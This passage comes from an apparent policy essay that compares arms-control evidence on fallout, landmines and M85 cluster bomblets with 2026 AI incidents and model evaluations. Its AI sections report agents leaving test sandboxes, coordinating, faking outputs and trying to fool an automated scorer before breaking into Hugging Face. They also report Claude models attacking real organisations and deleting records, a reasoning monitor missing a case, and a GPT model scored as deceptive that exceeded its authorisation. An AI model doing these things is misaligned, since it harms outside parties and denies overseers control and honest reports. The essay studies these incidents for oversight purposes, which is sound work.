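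The timing gives their claim some support. The world's stockpile peaked at 70,300 warheads in 1986, soon after the first WHO report and IPPNW's Nobel Prize, and had fallen to 12,331 by 2025. But it had grown for more than twenty years after the Boston papers. The largest cuts came as the Cold War ended, when both sides had strong political and financial reasons to reduce their arsenals anyway. The medical evidence may have made it easier for leaders to justify cuts, but little suggests that they would have kept the weapons without it.

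### The 2017 ban

IPPNW later helped create the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which promoted a complete ban. By then the medical case included climate effects. In a 2012 report, IPPNW estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could put nearly seven million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, damage harvests as far away as the United States and China, and threaten more than two billion people with famine.

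In 2017 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use them. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had pushed for the treaty, won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty.

The Ottawa landmine ban also went ahead without the United States, Russia and China, but many of its members had mines to destroy, whereas no member of the 2017 treaty had nuclear weapons to give up when it joined. The treaty can still stop members from acquiring them, and its supporters hope it will make possession shameful even for countries outside it. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, argue that the ban on cluster munitions has had this kind of effect on countries that never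 joined, although Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons openly. There is little sign of it so far in nuclear arsenals. In 2025 Abbasi and colleagues counted six countries that were enlarging theirs, including Britain, China and Russia.

### New studies and an expired treaty

In late 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create a panel of 21 independent scientists to study the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and society. The last comparable UN study dates from 1989. The panel is due to publish its final report in 2027. France, Russia and Britain voted against creating it. They may have expected the findings to embarrass them, or they may have thought the effects were already well enough known.

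WHO's member states had asked it to keep reporting on nuclear weapons and health, but it produced nothing after 1993, and the mandate expired in 2020. In May 2025, the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested many of its largest bombs, joined Samoa and Vanuatu in asking the World Health Assembly to restore the mandate. Abbasi and colleagues supported the proposal, partly so that WHO could supply evidence to the UN panel.

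Meanwhile, governments have abandoned limits they had already accepted. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues point out that, for the first time in decades, the two countries have no formal system for monitoring each other's arsenals. The researchers' database contains 17 new agreements with independent verification from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. The medical evidence did not weaken over that period. Wan and colleagues attribute the best years of inspection to a combination of trust and shared vulnerability that has since disappeared.

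### Why governments limited tests but kept the weapons

Fallout evidence succeeded only partly because governments trust measurements more than models. Scientists could measure strontium-90 in a tooth, but they had to estimate how many cancers it would cause, and they had not agreed on a number before the treaty. Kennedy also did not dispute the prediction that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people.

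What a country would have to give up by acting on the evidence mattered more. The superpowers could stop atmospheric tests and continue developing weapons underground. France and China had access to much the same science, but they were just starting to build their arsenals and would have given up more by signing, so they kept testing in the atmosphere. The fallout evidence had limited influence even in Washington. A month after the St. Louis group reported that some underground tests leaked, the Senate approved a treaty that allowed them. Countries had no similar substitute for the weapons themselves, and they would gain much more from hiding a few warheads than from secretly testing in the atmosphere, where others would probably detect the explosion.

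Responsibility for the harm was also clearer for testing than for nuclear war. Each atmospheric test added fallout to children's milk, including in the country that carried it out, and a government could prevent this by not testing. The deaths in the Boston model would happen only in a war, and governments said they kept nuclear weapons to prevent one. Doctors could not refute this with their figures, and supporters of deterrence could even use the same figures to argue that nobody would dare to attack. To answer them, physicians would have needed evidence about whether nuclear weapons make war more or less likely, and they had no special knowledge of that from medicine.

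## What do AI incidents show, and have they led to restrictions?

AI researchers have real incidents to study, whereas the doctors who modelled a nuclear attack on Boston had no such attack to examine. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computers, and the developers had records of most of what the agents did. How useful this evidence is to anyone else depends on who documents the incidents and what the law requires developers to disclose.

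### Who keeps the records?

Most public records of AI incidents rely on news reports. The AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and modelled on aviation safety records, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors attach press reports to each one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories automatically. These databases can show that a type of harm occurs but not how often, because events that no journalist hears about are left out and famous products get more coverage than obscure ones.

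Legal duties to report incidents should fill this gap. California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting laws for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act, Article 55) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a developer must report | Death, injury or catastrophe; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's list | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
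| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code gives 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | State officials | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Position at the end of 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

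An incident report in California need only give the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Officials may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the state's public records law does not apply to it. From 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary that leaves out the companies' names.

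SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the year's best-known incident, its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody had died or been injured. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Whether this exception applies is debatable, since OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The EU's reporting duty may not cover the attack either, because it concerns models on the European market and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

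A hospital's casualty register is a much better source than AI incident reports. Coupland and Korver knew how many mine patients two hospitals had admitted in a year, so they could work out what share had lost a foot. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often agents run, so outsiders can't turn a count of incidents into a rate. Surgeons in different countries could also sort wounds into the same three Red Cross grades. AI developers have no common unit for incidents, so an attack by 700 OpenAI agents and a single run of Anthropic's model Claude each count as one.

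The first record of an AI incident usually belongs to the company whose model caused it, whereas the surgeons who documented mine injuries didn't work for mine manufacturers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of cases across the major companies. Even a good log would miss incidents that an agent concealed well enough, just as hospital records left out people who died on the way to hospital.

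### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. It meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face.

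Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one started looking for ways to cheat. They soon found a method that would have worked. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had first said, in July, that they were after the answers.

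Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had altered the company's public models or data. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August adds that the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the network and copied four private code repositories. Neither company reported any injuries.

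OpenAI's report also contains a damaging list of dates:

- **26 May:** around this date, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and paused the tests for two days.
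- **11–13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its own agents with the intrusion, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

People had evidence of the problem six weeks before the attack but did too little about it, or nothing. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

METR's investigation is the best independent evidence about any AI incident so far. It includes written reasons for the models' actions, whereas a surgeon's records show a wound but not why someone caused it. But the investigation had serious limits. The investigators had six days on site and could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed no lies in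 its work but were not confident they would have caught any. At least 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small and easy to spot.

OpenAI also set the scope, asking for an analysis of only the week from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing to carry out the analysis. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Investigators who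 need a company's invitation are still in a weaker position to record harm than surgeons, who see the wounded in the course of their work.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, had ended in an attack on a real organisation. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a proper rate, but it is uncertain because the review missed a set of runs, in which Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

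All four cases happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, and a configuration error meant that it did. Anthropic describes the results in an assessment it published in September:

- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
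- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it had changed its view. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, each time giving it clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what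 Claude wrote.

It couldn't find a single root cause in training, and its audits before release had given no warning of anything this serious. When it tried new monitoring tools on the old transcripts, the tools that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that nothing was real led the monitor to the same conclusion. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks and with wider access than it had at OpenAI.

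These models, like OpenAI's, were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test. This case is a little harder to blame on a faulty test, because Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

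### What the UN panel concluded

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members. On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first brief on a particular issue, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which deals with the Hugging Face attack.

Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that let it do so. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that all three conditions had occurred together in a real system. The panel says the obvious reading of the incident is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents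 that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done.

The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen, but it says this uncertainty is no reason to assume the systems will stay controllable. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems, but doesn't recommend any restriction. It also says that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

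The evidence of concealment is weaker than the press release suggests. In a summary of METR's investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents tried hard to fool the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. One of the worst examples his team found was a misleading description of a malicious code change. A system that learns to fool a scorer may later fool a person, but this is a prediction rather than a finding.

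The panel's independence is also in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the panel has close links to donors who helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic. The reported links matter more for the panel's interpretation than for its facts, which anyone can check against the reports of its sources, the two companies and METR.

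### Who did what after the breaches?

| Date in 2026 | Response | Who imposed it | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the research model behind the attack | OpenAI | No |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | OpenAI | No |
| 24 August | Alabama demands information from OpenAI | Alabama's attorney general | Yes, but it doesn't limit any model |
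| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI | No |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The companies, by agreement with President Trump | No |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | California's attorney general | Only if a court makes an order |

OpenAI's own measures most clearly meet the causal test. It shut down the research model because of what that model had done. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) reported the pause announced on 18 August, and Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) links the slowdown to the attack, which had surprised company officials. OpenAI had other reasons to look careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a coalition of states had written to it that month, saying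 that its failure to make its products safe posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to their residents. But the states were reacting to the same attack, and without it a pause in August would have been very unlikely.

The September pause followed a new incident. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI (November 2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Evidence drove this restriction as well, and it left something behind, because OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access. Together the two pauses lasted less than a month, and OpenAI alone decided when they ended. (Its decision that autumn to hold back a model after safety tests relied on evaluations, not incidents.)

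The White House Accord is a much weaker case. Under it, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Like the openness and expert checks in Burnham's proposed compact, these steps don't limit what a company may build or release.

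It isn't clear that the breaches produced the Accord, either. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). By then the attack had been public for nearly two months and METR's report for almost three weeks. He signed the Accord 15 days after the remark, which would be an odd sequence if the evidence from July had persuaded him. Officials may have been negotiating all along while he spoke for effect, or he may have seen no conflict between dismissing human extinction and wanting companies to stop their agents from hacking each other. The companies had their own motives too, since they probably preferred a voluntary federal scheme to more subpoenas and lawsuits from the states. The breaches may have contributed to the Accord, but we can't conclude much more from the order of events.

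California's lawsuit grew out of the attack. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about safety. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling it "only one of 80 known incidents", though that number is hard to interpret without a standard definition of an incident. The state also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a legal concept far older than computers, and it covers conduct that interferes with the health or safety of a whole community. Bonta can therefore sue over an event that the state's own AI law did not require OpenAI to report.

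If he wins, a judge could issue a binding order based on the evidence. OpenAI's list of missed warnings would help his case, because what was "foreseeable" depends largely on who knew what in May and June. Using the list this way may also lead other developers to publish less.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The attack evidently changed the company's public position. But the request does not itself restrict frontier AI, and a company under investigation has good reason to make such a request.

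The binding laws give the least support to the idea that incidents lead to restrictions, because they all came before the breaches of 2026. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York enacted their laws in 2025. Legislators acted on what they expected AI to do. Since agents broke into other companies in 2026, the limits on training have come from OpenAI itself.

### Failed safeguards, few victims

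Apart from harms to chatbot users, the incidents of 2026 have produced hardly any victims whom campaigners could present to a parliament, whereas Coupland and Korver's evidence came from 757 wounded patients. Hugging Face lost private code and data, and one company lost records.

The incidents prove that safeguards failed and that agents will attack outsiders without being told to. Because the targets were real, this is stronger evidence than an evaluation can provide. But it most directly supports the modest remedy of sealing test environments better. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. A sceptic can accept every fact in METR's report and conclude that companies need this remedy but no limits on what they build or sell.

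To argue for more, researchers have to show that the problem lies in the model as well as its surroundings. Coupland drew the same distinction between what a weapon's design does and what its user does. Anthropic found some evidence of a problem in the models when it rebuilt the faulty exercise as a simulation and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30%. The exercise was the same, so the difference must come from the models, and a limit on models that score badly would at least make sense. However, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how well the 30% predicts what they would do to a real company.

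Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, and suggested it might be the last one. For the attack to serve as a warning, people have to see it as evidence that something worse could happen. The UN panel looked at the same facts and declined to estimate the probability of a worse event.

The lack of a binding restriction is also only weak evidence that none will follow, because OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack less than five months ago. The landmine ban came six years after Coupland and Korver's paper, and the test ban treaty came nine years after the contamination of the *Lucky Dragon*.

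## Can tests of AI models justify restrictions before harm occurs?

Evaluations are supposed to provide evidence for restrictions before something goes wrong, which incidents can't do. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited three models because of test results. But tests measure how well a model does a task, or how it behaves along the way, rather than harm itself, so researchers have to infer from the results what damage the model could do in the world.

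### From a test score to expected damage

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) quotes Anthropic's report that plans made with the model were 2.53 times as good as those made without it. Getting from that result to a claim about harm takes several more steps.

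| Step | In the Opus 4 trial | Measured or judged? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Judged: testers pick a task they think resembles part of a real attack |
| The score | 2.53 times the plan quality of the internet-only group | Measured, once someone has decided how to grade a plan |
| What a real user could do | Get the materials, do the laboratory work, avoid arrest | Judged |
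| Marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to what people could already do | How much likelier a successful attack becomes | Partly measured, through the internet-only group |
| Expected damage | The added chance of an attack, multiplied by the number of people it would hurt | Judged |

The judged steps can easily swamp the measured one. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000, and that each has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, and a model that makes success 2.53 times as likely adds about 15. If each attacker starts with one chance in 1,000, the same model adds about 1,500. I.e. the same test result is compatible with a small problem and a very large one. (Every figure here except the 2.53 is invented, and a plan that is 2.53 times as good need not be 2.53 times as likely to work.)

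The internet-only group makes this a better test than most, because it shows what the model adds to a search engine, though not what it adds to other AI systems that an attacker could use instead. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* uses the same baseline, describing protections meant to block help beyond what is "already possible without large language models". The second model to reach some level of ability may add very little risk, but if every developer reasoned this way, only the first would ever have to be careful.

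### Biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The capability threshold at issue for Opus 4 in Anthropic's safety policy was whether the model could meaningfully help novices make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic did not find that it could, but wrote that the trial result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", its name for the stronger safeguards that the threshold triggers. Outside experts who probed the model also told the company that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

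Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public, but added software that monitors users' requests and the model's answers and blocks a narrow class of weapons information. It also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, so that copying a file as large as a frontier model would take a long time. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

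A "cannot rule out" standard reverses the usual burden of proof. Campaigners against landmines had to prove that mines caused unacceptable harm while armies kept using them. Under Anthropic's policy, the stronger safeguards apply unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so they apply when the company is unsure. In the 1950s, opponents of nuclear testing similarly argued that governments should suspend tests while experts disagreed about the cancer risk.

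The reversal makes sense when the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm, as they probably were here. It is harder to say how much doubt should justify a more burdensome restriction. The reversal also means that a test too poor to rule out danger will trigger safeguards even if the model is safe.

The company also decides what it has ruled out. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, it announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards, although its public policy still did not define them, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the revision, but a treaty member cannot rewrite its obligations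 this easily.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the nine-week head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available, citing a large increase in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

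*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. The evidence is much better for exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that mostly measure how well a model builds working attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

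Models had already scored close to the maximum on every available benchmark for finding flaws, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase may not show that newer models are better at finding flaws, because the organisations had also started spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

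This only partly supports Anthropic's claim, but it supports the company's decision fairly well. An attacker must be able to both find flaws and exploit them. If earlier models could already find flaws, then a jump in exploiting them supplied the missing ability.

It was less clear what a real attacker could do with the model. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones. It completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. But Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the testers could not determine whether the model could seriously damage well-defended systems.

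*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, urged officials to treat the model as a national security risk that required urgent action. The limit on access remained Anthropic's own, and the company lifted most of it after nine weeks. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The restriction had some value because it gave companies nine weeks to patch their software, but it was largely over before Epoch AI's review of the evidence for it came out on 11 June.

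### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. In August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in some training, citing concern about the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. Both the evaluations and the attack therefore contributed to that pause.

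After earlier doubts, OpenAI had concluded by September that Astra reached Critical, the company's highest threshold. OpenAI still released the model, though the finding led it to limit access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers got the model's most powerful hacking abilities.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than its predecessor on a different kind of test. Two evaluations measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done, and it scored worse on both, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain,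 said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

These tests measured what the model tends to do, whereas the tests of Opus 4 and Mythos Preview measured what those models can do. This makes the argument for restrictions simpler, because it doesn't depend on a terrorist or criminal misusing the model. An ordinary customer who gives the model access to email and files could be harmed. But showing that a model is "worse than the last version" doesn't show how much damage either version would cause. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that OpenAI had not released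 enough information to tell how likely this model was to cause harm.

The test results can explain why OpenAI dropped the version between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The company was still under political pressure over the Hugging Face attack, but that can't explain the decision, because it released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI also gave up little by dropping the version, since customers had a newer model within about two months.

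No regulator ordered any of these limits. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees them. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). The committee is a real check, but it is internal to OpenAI.

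On the day OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1, it also proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would make the reversed burden of proof a general rule. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

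### How a test can mislead

A model may fail a task only because the testers gave up too soon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention not to underestimate a model's full abilities among the features that developers' policies share. This is hard to do. Some early comparisons found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5, partly because testers had an earlier version of it and partly because both models scored near the top of the scale. The usual response is to leave a margin, so the test in Anthropic's policy is whether a model is *sufficiently far* below a threshold. Incomplete testing is also a reason for more caution, since it shows only the minimum a model can do.

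Rare behaviour is a bigger problem because tests can easily miss it. In its July review, Anthropic found a rate of one attack in about 23,500 test runs. At that rate, a safety team that watched 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of seeing no attacks. It would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Models also detect that they are being tested, which may make them behave better than they would in real use. It may also make them behave worse. In Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise, the two newer models that did harm had identified it as a simulation and might have behaved better outside it, in which case the test was too harsh. Rerunning the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real was a better test, but that method requires a real incident.

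Tests can also overstate or understate the danger a model poses in the real world. For ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, the testers turn off standard security protections before the model begins, which exaggerates what it could do to a well-run company. Other tests understate the danger. Baronchelli's research found that testing AI agents one at a time does not always predict how they behave together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A test of one agent would have missed much of what made the group that attacked Hugging Face dangerous.

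Most published scores come from the companies that sell the models, and Epoch AI had to take many of its figures from their reports. A developer can protect a launch by hiding a danger or gain publicity by announcing one. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a critic who suspected hype and complained that Anthropic was describing a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. The best reply is to let outsiders test the models. American and British government testers examined Opus 4 before its release, and the British testers' results for Mythos Preview broadly agreed with Anthropic's.

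GPT-6.1 had much less of this. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, noted that OpenAI had not said publicly what staying within scope and authorisation meant, and called for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the problem in place. If a later version passed the same two evaluations, that would therefore be weaker evidence of a fix than it seems.

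### The M85 bomblet

Governments have relied on makers' tests of weapons before. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters many small bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill people long afterwards, as mines do. In 2007 more than 90 states were working towards a ban on cluster munitions, and some wanted to exempt reliable types, whose bomblets had a self-destruct mechanism or failed less than 1% of the time. Their best example was the M85, an Israeli bomblet that is supposed to blow itself up if it doesn't explode on impact.

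*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared official trials of the M85 bomblet with clearance teams' findings in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired it the year before. In Norwegian army trials in 2006, 104 of 9,408 bomblets failed, or 1.11%. At the three Lebanese sites with good enough data, the failure rates were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. Each shell held 49 bomblets, so the researchers could calculate these rates without Israel's records by working out how many shells had hit a site and counting the duds. The rates would have been higher if they had included shells that failed to open properly.

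The Norwegian trials were careful, but they provided very little evidence about the self-destruct mechanism, the feature that was supposed to justify the exemption. The range was flat, hard gravel, so nearly every bomblet exploded on landing. Only 35 self-destruct mechanisms were needed, and nine of those failed. Without any self-destruct mechanisms, the failure rate would have been 1.38%. Bomblets also failed more often when the gun crew used a bigger propellant charge, which made the shell spin faster, and Israel's guns could use bigger charges than Norway's.

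British commanders had already relied on a figure like this. In Iraq in 2003, their army fired 102,802 M85 bomblets, assuming that 0.74% would fail, which would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there usually found two or three duds per shell and sometimes four. King and colleagues calculate that this rate would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 duds in total.

The Lebanese figures can't be treated as an average for the weapon, because clearance teams heard only about sites where duds remained. At another site, a different organisation estimated 1.5% to 3%. Chris Clark, who ran the UN's clearance programme in southern Lebanon, put the average at 6% or more, according to IPS News. One of the study's three authors worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which wanted a ban, although another was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment. But even the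 lowest estimate is above 1%, and the ground in Lebanon was mostly hard, which makes the bomblets more likely to explode on impact.

The gap badly damaged the case for an exemption. If the best available bomblet failed about ten times as often in war as in tests, a state could pass the test and still leave many duds behind. King and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify a 1% rule. They also pointed out that a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon, where Israel fired roughly four million of all types.

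The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, has no exemption for a low failure rate. It excludes only some weapons with a few larger bomblets that each seek a single target. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA side event at the 13th Meeting of States Parties* credits the study with a key role in the campaign and with informing the negotiations. The organisation is praising its own work, and Norway and Austria had suspended their use of the M85 before the study appeared. Still, the study answered the exemption's supporters on reliability, which they had chosen as the basis for their case.

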